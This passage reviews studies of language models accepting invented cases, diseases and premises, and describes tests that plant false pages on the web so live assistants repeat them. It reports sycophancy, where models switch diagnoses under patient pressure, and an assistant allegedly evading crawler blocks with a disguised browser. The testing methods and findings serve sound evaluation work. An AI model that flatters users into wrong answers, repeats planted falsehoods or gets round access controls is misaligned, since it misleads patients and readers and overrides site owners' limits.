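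| District courts, PaLM 2 | 70.6% | 1.6% | 36% |
| District courts, Llama 2 | 0.0% | 24.0% | 12% |

On district court cases, GPT-3.5 did little better than a coin toss, which would have an average error of 50%. Answering "yes" when asked whether a case existed did not mean that it knew the case, since it said "yes" to 99.9% of the real district court cases but was wrong 99.6% of the time when asked for the citation of one.

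With the plain question used for the table, Llama 2 accepted between 70% and 84% of the real cases and none of the invented ones. For appeals and district courts, it had the lowest average error of the three models. Dahl and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 denied the existence of every case, real or invented, but it did this only when the prompt included three solved examples. The last example was an invented case with the answer "No", which the model may just have repeated.

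Llama 2 probably did not achieve this by recalling the cases, because it got essentially every citation wrong for those two levels of court. It may have relied on a clue in the invented names. "SolarFlare Technologies" sounds like a fictional company, and many of the real cases were decades old. A tester could remove this clue by combining party names from different real cases in the same court and decade, then checking that no case with the new name exists.

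The researchers also tested false premises about real cases. They asked what a judge had argued in dissent when the judge had not dissented, and what year the Supreme Court had overruled a decision it had never overruled. PaLM 2 accepted the false premise every time. GPT-3.5 described a nonexistent Supreme Court dissent in 39.3% of its answers and a nonexistent appeals court dissent in 78.2%, and it gave a year for an overruling that never happened in 82.2%. The last figure may partly reflect the model following instructions, because the overruling question told it to provide the year only, which left little room to correct the mistake.

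Llama 2 accepted at most 2.9% of these false premises, but it often rejected them by denying that a real case or judge existed. Dahl and colleagues counted these answers as successes because the model had not supplied the false information. A user who was told that a sitting justice did not exist would not call that a success. A stricter rule would give credit only if the model rejected the part of the question that was false.

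### Legal tools that search real case law

The models in that experiment answered from memory, so a system that can look up cases should do better. Legal publishers made strong claims for such systems. In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG reduced hallucinations in its Westlaw research tool "to nearly zero".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested this claim on three commercial tools, with OpenAI's GPT-4 for comparison. They wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered their plan before running the test, and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly said a source supported a claim. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool refused, did not address the question, or gave no citation for a true claim.

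The legal research tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, was the most accurate, answering 65% of the questions correctly. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, was accurate on 42% and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two tools. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

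Those incomplete answers make Ask Practical Law AI look more reliable than it was, because a tool cannot hallucinate on a question it declines to answer. Among complete answers, about 21% from Lexis+ AI were hallucinations, compared with about 44% from Westlaw and more than 40% from Ask Practical Law AI. Both Thomson Reuters tools therefore hallucinated often when they gave a full answer, although their overall hallucination rates were far apart.

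Westlaw's tool described a nonexistent paragraph in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. Ask Practical Law AI received a question based on the false premise that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's decision legalizing same-sex marriage, when she had in fact joined the majority. The tool did not correct the mistake and added further false information about the case.

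The questions also covered ordinary legal research, so the 17% to 33% range does not measure how often the tools accepted false premises. In another error, Lexis+ AI applied an abortion-law standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The case and the standard were real, so a test built only on invented items would not have caught this error.

Search does not fully solve the problem of false premises, partly because most search programs look for similar text. A search for a dissent that nobody wrote can return the real judgment and articles about it, and a search for an invented case can return real cases with similar names or subjects. The model has to notice that none of the results contains what the user asked for, which is harder than noticing that the search returned nothing.

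### Citations produced from memory

A model can also invent a case when the user's question contains no false premise. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, May 2026) tested 21 models on naming real authorities without searching. It used about 24,000 test items based on 1,000 recent U.S. judicial opinions. In one task, the model read a legal question based on an opinion and had to list the cases the court had cited. In another, it received some of those citations and had to supply the rest.

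No model reached an F1 score of 7 out of 100 on either task. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 6.80 and 6.35. SaulLM-54B, a model with extra training on legal text, scored 3.77 and 4.06. The tasks are hard because a citation such as "466 U.S. 668" counts as correct only if the volume, series and page are all right.

The researchers were more interested in how the models failed. They defined a misleading answer rate, which covers only answers that scored 40 or less:

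misleading answer rate = low-scoring answers that named a specific case or citation / all low-scoring answers

When they did not know the authorities, 20 of the 21 models named some anyway more than 94% of the time. The exception, GPT-5-mini, did so 89% of the time.

This figure does not show how often models invent cases, because a court cites only some of the cases it could have cited, and a model that names a different case that is real and relevant gets a low score and counts as misleading. Chen and colleagues had reviewers check a sample of the unmatched citations to separate real cases from fabricated ones, but the main scores do not separate them. The prompt also told the models to act as legal research experts and list the citations directly, which made them less likely to answer that they did not know. When the researchers added an instruction to express uncertainty, the models made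 up fewer citations but did not get more of them right.

The models did much better at checking citations than at producing them. On two tasks that supplied a citation or case and asked whether it was right, scores ranged from 40 to 96. But these tasks have the same weakness as a test with only real cases, because a model that favors one answer can score well without knowing the law. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a tiny model, scored 90.81 at verifying cases but 0.06 at listing citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.37 at verifying cases. The tiny model is unlikely to know more case law than Claude, so its high score may come from a tendency to answer "correct" or "incorrect" that happened to suit the mix of items. Separate error rates for right and wrong citations would show whether it does.

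### Invented details in medical prompts

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each ordinary except for one fabricated laboratory test, physical sign or disease, and had physicians check them. They gave the cases to six models and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the fabricated detail.

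This happened in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* quotes two of the answers. One model described "Casper-Lew Syndrome" as a rare neurological condition with fever, neck stiffness and headaches, and another described "Helkand Disease" as a rare genetic disorder that causes malabsorption and diarrhea. Fever, neck stiffness and headaches are typical of meningitis, so the first model may have taken its description from a real disease or from the patient in the prompt.

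A warning in the prompt reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six models, from 53% to 23%. Setting the models to always give their most probable output made no significant difference. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* presents the results as a reason to build tools that can spot dubious input and respond with caution.

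The benefit of the warning is hard to judge because every case contained a fabrication. A warning could also make a model doubt real tests and diseases that were rare in its training data, and in an experiment without such items, that doubt would look like pure improvement. The made-up Model A shows how serious this problem could be. A tester could try each warning on a second set of 300 cases in which the unusual detail is real.

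*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, October 2026) examined sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, using invented diseases and real ones for comparison. Nine models acted as doctors in 1,391 cases. Each model read a patient's symptoms and listed its five most likely diagnoses. Another model, playing the patient, then argued for a particular diagnosis over three turns without adding any new symptoms. Depending on the conversation, that diagnosis was correct, a plausible alternative, a real but unrelated disease, or an invented one such as "Avernex syndrome".

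The table shows how often four of the models made the invented disease their leading diagnosis.

| Model | Adopted the invented disease |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% |

MedGemma is a version of Gemma with further medical training, which apparently halved the rate. The two commercial models did far better, so the high rates that Omar and colleagues found with older models may no longer apply to the chatbots most people use. But the two experiments measured different errors. Making an invented disease the leading diagnosis is more serious than elaborating on one detail of a case, and a model that avoids the first error may still make the second.

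Four of the seven open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) adopted the invented disease, Avernex syndrome, more often than the real but unrelated one. This may be because a model has learned the real disease's symptoms, which do not fit the patient, but has learned nothing that would rule out Avernex syndrome.

A model may treat an invented name as evidence about the thing it names. Manoranjan and colleagues mention other recent work in which models inferred what an invented drug did from the form of its name. Testers should therefore avoid name endings that suggest a type of drug or disease, unless they want to study that inference.

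GPT-5.6 Luna rarely accepted an invented disease, but when the patient insisted on one, the model changed its leading diagnosis in 24.0% of conversations, usually to a third disease that nobody had proposed. A tester who checked only whether the model accepted the invention would have missed almost all of these changes. They seem to result more from pressure than from belief in the disease. Across the models, a patient who expressed only mild doubt and named no disease changed the leading diagnosis more often than most patients who argued for a particular disease.

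A model can also be wrong to keep its original diagnosis. About 60% of the cases came from DiagnosisArena, a difficult set on which OpenAI's o3 names the correct diagnosis only 51.1% of the time. A model that ignored every patient's suggestion would reject all the invented diseases, but it would also keep its own mistakes when the patient was right. The conversations in which the patient proposes the correct diagnosis expose this problem, as obscure real cases do in a legal test.

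### Doctors who receive an invented diagnosis

An invented disease can also show what people do with a model's false answer. Researchers at Lille University Hospital in France, led by Bastien Le Guellec, gave a diagnostic assistant hidden instructions to propose a nonexistent disease, "neurocadmiumatosis", as the most likely diagnosis. They then asked 41 doctors to interpret brain scans with its help. The Japanese technology writer Yamashita (2026) reports in *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用 見抜けた医師との差は？* that 18 of them (44%) put the invented disease on their own list of possible diagnoses.

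The article's headline overstates this result by describing it as 44% of residents trusting the disease. Fifteen of the 18 still put the correct diagnosis first and listed neurocadmiumatosis second or third. Their median confidence in it was 37%, compared with 80% for their first choice. The assistant also raised the doctors' overall accuracy from 52% to 61%, and those who accepted the invented disease improved about as much as those who rejected it.

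Of the 26 doctors with six months or less of training in neuroradiology, 18 (69%) accepted the disease, compared with none of the 15 with more training. With only 15 people, the true rate among the more experienced doctors could be as high as 18%, but that is still far below 69%. Much like a model that meets an unfamiliar name, the less experienced doctors could not tell whether the disease was invented or just one they had not learned about.

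The experiment measures whether a doctor would catch an invented disease in the assistant's output. This matters more as such errors become rarer and doctors have less reason to check. The researchers planted the disease through the assistant's instructions, so the experiment does not measure how often a model would invent one unprompted.

### Guessing about real facts

Tests whose questions have real answers measure a related but different behavior. AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions and reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses when it cannot answer correctly. In autumn 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. These figures do not establish that Astra would make up accounts of invented cases or that Argon would decline to, though both would be natural to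 expect.

One reason is that the rate, like the misleading answer rate for citations, covers only the questions that a model fails. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 12 of the other 20. Its rate is 60%. Another answers 30 correctly and guesses wrongly on 14 of the other 70, for a rate of 20%. The second model has a much lower rate but gives more false answers. (These numbers are made up.)

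AA-Omniscience also differs in that it asks only about things that exist, and every question has a true answer. A model that is unsure when a real treaty took effect may remember roughly when its signatories negotiated it, so it can reasonably guess. If the treaty is invented, the model has nothing to narrow the guess. A model that guesses freely about half-remembered facts might still notice that it has never encountered a name. A cautious model might decline to give the year of an invented treaty but still accept that the treaty exists. Such a model could pass a test on real facts and still fail to notice a false premise.

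In tests by Dahl and colleagues, the models that did better on real cases did worse on invented ones. GPT-3.5 had the lowest hallucination rate of the three models on questions about real cases (69%), followed by PaLM 2 and then Llama 2 (88%). On invented cases, this order was reversed at every level of court. Llama 2's tendency to deny that real cases exist probably contributed to its 88% rate, but it also did worse than GPT-3.5 at giving the citations of Supreme Court cases, which that tendency did not affect.

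To compare Astra and Argon properly, a tester could take several hundred obscure factual questions, write a matching question about an invented item for each, using the same wording and the same kind of name, and mix the two sets together. The tester would then report how often each model guessed wrongly about the real items, how often it denied that they existed, and how often it described the invented ones.

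## Testing live assistants with planted pages

If a live assistant repeats an invented fact that a tester published on the open web, the tester has to work out where the assistant got it without seeing the product's training data, its search index or the hidden instructions the company adds to the context.

The company can change any of these at any time, and one product may use several models. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the search company DuckDuckGo runs its AI search tool and chatbot on five models from Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get answers from different models. A swap test also requires fixed search results, but the tester controls only the page, its publication date and the question.

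### How a planted fact reaches an answer

A planted fact can reach an answer by four routes. The assistant may also make up an answer that happens to resemble the page.

| Explanation | What happens | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A developer includes the page in the training text of a later model. | Compare the publication date with the model's training cutoff, and ask with search off. |
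| Search index | A search company copies the page in advance, and the assistant receives an extract. | Ask with search off, and look for a crawler's visit in the server log. |
| Live page fetch | The assistant opens the page after the user asks. | Look for a visit in the server log just after the question. |
| The user's own material | The fact is in an uploaded file or in an earlier conversation that the assistant has stored. | Use a new account with no files or history. |
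| Invention | The assistant makes up an answer from the name or the wording of the question. | Plant a detail too specific to guess, and ask about a twin name published nowhere. |

If an assistant repeats a planted fact within a day of the page's publication, and its model finished training months earlier, the fact cannot have come from training. Newer models may have trained on the page, so the date no longer shows whether the fact came from training or search. Switching search off can then help, provided the switch stops every kind of search.

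To check whether the assistant requested a planted page, the tester needs access to the site's server log, which lists every request for a page. An empty log does not rule out search, since the assistant may have read an extract of the page in another company's index. Neither a logged visit nor a correct citation proves that the answer depended on the page.

The twin name makes the test a matched pair. Suppose a tester writes copyright acts for two invented countries, Dorvania and Keldria.

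1. The tester draws the number of categories in each Act at random from 1 to 100, then tosses a coin to decide which Act to publish.
2. The tester asks the assistant about both Acts before publishing either. Any details it gives at this stage are made up.
3. The tester publishes the chosen Act and records the time.
4. The tester asks about both Acts again in new conversations, with search on and with search off.
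5. The tester compares the answers with the Acts, and the times of the questions with the server log.

If the coin picks Dorvania, whose Act lists 23 categories, the main patterns are as follows.

| Dorvania, search on | Dorvania, search off | Keldria, search on | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Does not know | Does not know | The assistant used a search index or opened the page. |
| 23 | 23 | Does not know | The model learned the fact in training, or the switch did not stop every search. |
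| A wrong number | A wrong number | A wrong number | The assistant makes up answers. |
| Does not know | Does not know | Does not know | The search missed the page, or the assistant found it and did not trust it. |

The tester drew the number at random, so a single guess has a 1% chance of matching it, even if the assistant guesses some numbers more often than others. The chance of guessing two such numbers correctly is 0.01%.

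When a planted fact contains no number, the tester needs several pairs of names, with only one name in each pair published. The assistant describes both names, and a grader who does not know which one was published decides which description better fits the planted page. If the assistant were making up both descriptions, the grader would pick the published name about half the time, and would pick it in all of five pairs only about 3% of the time (0.5^5).

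### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania to show students how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she had training data in mind, particularly Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

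Her team planted the disease in early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. They published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work that has not been peer reviewed. Looking at screens and rubbing the eyes too much supposedly caused the condition.

The papers contained obvious clues for human readers. Their lead author was Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, a name that roughly means "lying loser", from a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. One paper stated that it and its 50 patients were made up. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their lab and listed funding from the Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a character in *The Simpsons*.

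In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called the invented disease bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to a *Nature* report recounted in Smithsonian magazine. Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* adds that Perplexity, a search engine that writes answers with citations, also treated the disease as real.

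Some questions named the disease, while others asked about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described only symptoms, the assistants first suggested ordinary conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They brought up bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen and blue-light glasses.

A peer-reviewed article then cited the fake research and described bixonimania as an emerging pigmentation condition around the eyes. The journal retracted the article after *Nature* contacted it, and the retraction notice mentioned three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. The preprint server has removed both fake papers.

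In spring 2026, ChatGPT's response to *Nature* described bixonimania as probably a made-up or fringe label, but a few days later its output described the disease as real. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. Two answers are too few to support or refute that claim.

### Which route bixonimania took

The symptom conversations are the best evidence that the assistants drew on the planted text. A model that had never encountered the word "bixonimania" would be extremely unlikely to coin it for a patient with pink eyelids. If the question did not mention blue light, Gemini's mention of it also points to the planted text, because a model guessing from the ending "-mania" would probably describe a mental illness. Copilot's remark is weak evidence, since a model could say the same of any unfamiliar disease.

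The timing suggests that the assistants found the text by searching. Tangermann reports that they began to describe the disease within weeks of the papers appearing, and developers usually take months to train and release a model. Copilot and Perplexity also routinely search the web. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, an AI-generated summary, attributes the answers partly to training data, but in April 2024 that was the less likely source.

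Two simple checks would have made the case much stronger. Running the assistants with search off could have shown whether their answers came from search or from training. Asking about a second invented disease that was never published could have shown how readily each assistant described any disease it was given by name. Osmanovic Thunström mentions neither check in the interview. She does say that the assistants picked up both the blog posts and the preprints. A tester could verify this by putting a different invented detail in each document and seeing which details appear in the answers.

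It is too late to run these checks on bixonimania. The disease now has a Wikipedia page and has been in the news, so a search will find accounts of the hoax, and newer models may have trained on them. ChatGPT's two answers in 2026 may have differed because it found different pages, or because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

### Cloudflare's unlisted websites

A planted page can also show whether an assistant obtains text that a website's owner has tried to withhold. For this test, the text has to be unique but doesn't have to be false.

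Cloudflare, which handles traffic for websites and sells tools for blocking bots, describes such a test of Perplexity in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025). Its staff bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed. Each site had a robots.txt file containing a request for automated visitors to stay away. Such a file cannot stop them, so Cloudflare also blocked the two crawlers that Perplexity publicly acknowledges. When the staff asked Perplexity about the domains, it still described their contents in detail.

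Cloudflare reported that after it blocked Perplexity's acknowledged crawlers, requests came from a program that identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and used internet addresses outside Perplexity's published range. When Cloudflare blocked this program too, Perplexity answered from other websites and no longer gave details from the test pages. The second block works like a closed-book run because Perplexity had to answer without access to them.

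Cloudflare's test domains were new and unindexed, so Perplexity could not have obtained their contents from training or an existing search index. The questions named the domains, so Perplexity had addresses to open. Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, whose crawler read the robots.txt file and stopped crawling.

Perplexity disputed the analysis. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* quotes the company's claim that Cloudflare had confused it with BrowserBase, a cloud browser service responsible for 3 to 6 million requests a day. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, at most 1.5% of that traffic. Perplexity (2025) also said it fetches pages only when a user's request requires them, and does not store them for future use or train models on them.

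If Perplexity is right about BrowserBase, Cloudflare greatly overestimated the scale of the disguised crawling. But that error would not explain how Perplexity could describe the test pages. Perplexity says it fetches pages on request, which is consistent with its having opened the test pages live. The companies therefore mostly disagree about whether a program that opens a page for one user has to obey rules against bots. Cloudflare did not report how many questions it asked, and it has a commercial interest in the dispute because it sells protection against bots.

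### Reddit's decoy post

The discussion site Reddit used a similar method to support a lawsuit. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Perplexity and three data-scraping companies of bypassing the barriers that keep automated programs away from Google's search results, which contain extracts from Reddit posts. Reddit created a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and within hours Perplexity's answers contained its text. Reddit compared the post to a marked banknote and argued that Perplexity could have obtained the text only if it or the other companies had scraped Google's results.

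In a Reddit post quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Perplexity Responds To Reddit Lawsuit Over Data Access*, Perplexity replied that it summarises and cites Reddit discussions, much as people share links. Huppert, Sigmon and Webb (2025), in *Reddit Sues Perplexity Alleging Illegal Scraping of Google Excerpts*, also note its claim that it does not train foundation models. Neither statement explains how the test post got into Perplexity's answers, since text that appears within hours has almost certainly come through search rather than training.

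In court, Perplexity (2026) argued that Reddit had described a single instance and was speculating about how the post had reached Perplexity. It also argued that it would not itself be bypassing a barrier by using search results that someone else had scraped.

According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge declined to dismiss the claims that Perplexity had circumvented an access barrier and joined a conspiracy, but dismissed those for unjust enrichment and unfair competition. At this stage, a court considers only whether the allegations would support a claim if true, so the ruling does not confirm the result of the test.

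If only Google could reach the post, the text must have passed through Google somehow. But the test did not identify who took it, since Reddit alleged that Perplexity "and/or" the other companies did the scraping. Because the test used a single post, the text could also have leaked by accident.

More posts would make Reddit's test stronger, just as using about 100 search terms strengthened Google's 2010 test of Bing. Reddit could plant 20 posts, each containing a different random phrase, and hide ten of them from Google as well. If Perplexity's answers included only phrases from the ten posts visible to Google, an accidental leak would be a very unlikely explanation. To identify the scraper, Google would have to show each suspect a different phrase.

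### A hot-dog champion

In February 2026, BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested whether assistants would repeat a false claim from a single web page. He spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. He based the ranking on the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which does not exist. The other names were invented reporters and real ones who had given permission.

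Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and the AI answers at the top of Google's search results repeated his claims when he asked about the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists. Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. The article, which the Namibian Sun reprinted as *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes*, adds that the other chatbots sometimes noted that the claims might be a joke.

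The assistants must have found Germain's page by searching, since a day is far too short for it to have entered their training data. They are also unlikely to have made up the ranking, because they repeated what was on the page. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) nevertheless discusses the test as a case of corrupted training data.

Claude's result is harder to interpret because Claude may have read the article and rejected it, searched without finding it, or answered without searching. Only the first would show good judgment about sources. The server log of Germain's website might have shown whether Claude opened the page, although Claude could have read an extract elsewhere.

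The test also provides little evidence about subjects that many people write about. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that hardly anybody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so there was probably nothing to contradict the planted article. The question also presupposed that such a ranking made sense. Germain could have controlled for this by asking about a similar subject with no planted page, such as the best pie-eating technology journalists. An assistant that named a champion there too would have been accepting the premise and making up an answer.

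Publicity soon spoiled the test for anyone who wanted to repeat it. On February 25, a reader of Schneier's blog posted an answer from the chatbot Grok that correctly described the article as a deliberate fake and explained what Germain had done. By then Grok could find reports exposing the hoax, so its answer does not show that it is better at detecting hoaxes.

### The false report of Donald Trump's death

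DuckDuckGo's Search Assist puts a short AI-written answer above the search results. In June 2026, it reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7 and that Vice President JD Vance had also died of the disease, though both men were alive.

Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group that tries to get false stories into AI products, had invented the story of Vance's death from rabies as a running joke. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited a false article on the site WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. According to one of the news reports collected in the database entry, WKNA49 had taken the story from the Reddit group and published it as news.

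The false story almost certainly reached the answer through search. DuckDuckGo explains in its help pages that Search Assist scans the web and writes its answers from one or two sources, which it cites. This answer cited an article containing the story, and the supposed death was less than three weeks old when the answer made the news. A model is also unlikely to have made up the same cause of death for the same two men by chance. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), another AI-generated summary, calls the case data poisoning, though that term usually refers to corrupted training data.

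DuckDuckGo said somebody had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist. The company corrected the answer and planned further updates. The ABC citation suggests a second fault, because the system cited a reputable source that did not support the claim. A reader who saw "ABC News" but did not open the link would have had more reason to believe the story.

Nobody designed this as an experiment, so it cannot show how often Search Assist repeats planted stories. Nobody wrote a list of questions in advance or counted the false stories that the product did not repeat. People notice and report these jokes only when an assistant repeats them.

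### Harm to readers and to the record

Anyone who uses a live assistant can become an unwitting participant in a test with planted pages. Somebody with an eye infection might read about bixonimania in an assistant's answer, decide that the problem is screen time, and put off seeing a doctor. Osmanovic Thunström consulted physicians and patients to make her experiment as harmless as possible, and the condition she chose sounds mild. But she could not control who saw the answers or what they did next.

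She could not control where the invented disease was repeated either. Removing the preprints did not remove the journal's citation, copies in web archives or any trace in a model's parameters. The researchers who cited the fake research evidently had not read it carefully, and a reader who trusted their article would have had no reason to suspect that the disease was invented. Testers should keep invented findings off preprint servers, encyclopedias and other records that people rely on for facts.

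Planted text also creates work for people who never agreed to take part. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes research in which short passages, even in single comments, led AI agents to produce spam or scam content. Volunteers on Reddit and Wikipedia have to find and remove such text, and they cannot tell whether a researcher or a scammer planted it.

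Testers have to weigh these harms against what the tests reveal. Companies rarely disclose how their assistants select sources, and Germain's article exposed a weakness that a dishonest business could exploit. The article used a claim about hot dogs, which nobody would rely on for an important decision. The bixonimania experiment gave more direct evidence about medical answers but put readers at greater risk.

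### Safer ways to run the test

Many questions about an assistant can be answered without putting a false claim on the open web.

| What the tester wants to know | Safer material |
|---|---|
| Does the assistant read a document correctly? | A private file, uploaded in the conversation |
| Does it open a page when given the address? | An unlisted page containing a random phrase |
| Does its search find new pages? | A public page with a harmless, unique phrase and a label that identifies it as a test |
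| Does it repeat false search results? | Simulated results, such as those Rousseau and colleagues used |
| Can a model learn planted facts in training? | A small model trained for the purpose, as in the experiments by Wei and colleagues |

Uploading the document privately protects the public best, but it tests only how the assistant reads it. It doesn't test whether the assistant would have found the document or trusted it as a search result. The company also receives the file, so the tester should check whether the settings let the company train on uploads.

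Simulated search results let a tester study dangerous claims, such as false medical advice, without exposing patients to them. However, the tester must be able to connect the model to a substitute search tool, and a company's finished product may filter its sources differently. If the test requires the live product, the false claim should be one that would harm nobody who acted on it, such as the winner of an imaginary contest. It should not involve real people unless they have agreed.

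Labeling a planted page as invented warns human readers, but it also changes the test. An assistant that reads "this is an invented example" may rightly decline to repeat the claim. Repeating it is a more serious error than repeating a claim from an unlabeled page, and the tester can also check whether the assistant passes the warning on to the user. The fake bixonimania paper contained such a warning, and the assistants' failure to mention it is more damning than believing an unlabeled paper about an obscure disease would have been.

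Before publishing, the tester should set an end date for the test and keep a list of every planted page. When the test ends, it is better to replace the false text with an explanation than to delete the page, so that anyone who follows an old link or citation learns that the claim was invented. The tester should also search for copies on other sites and ask their owners to correct them. Some copies will remain, so the claim should be harmless enough that this does not matter.
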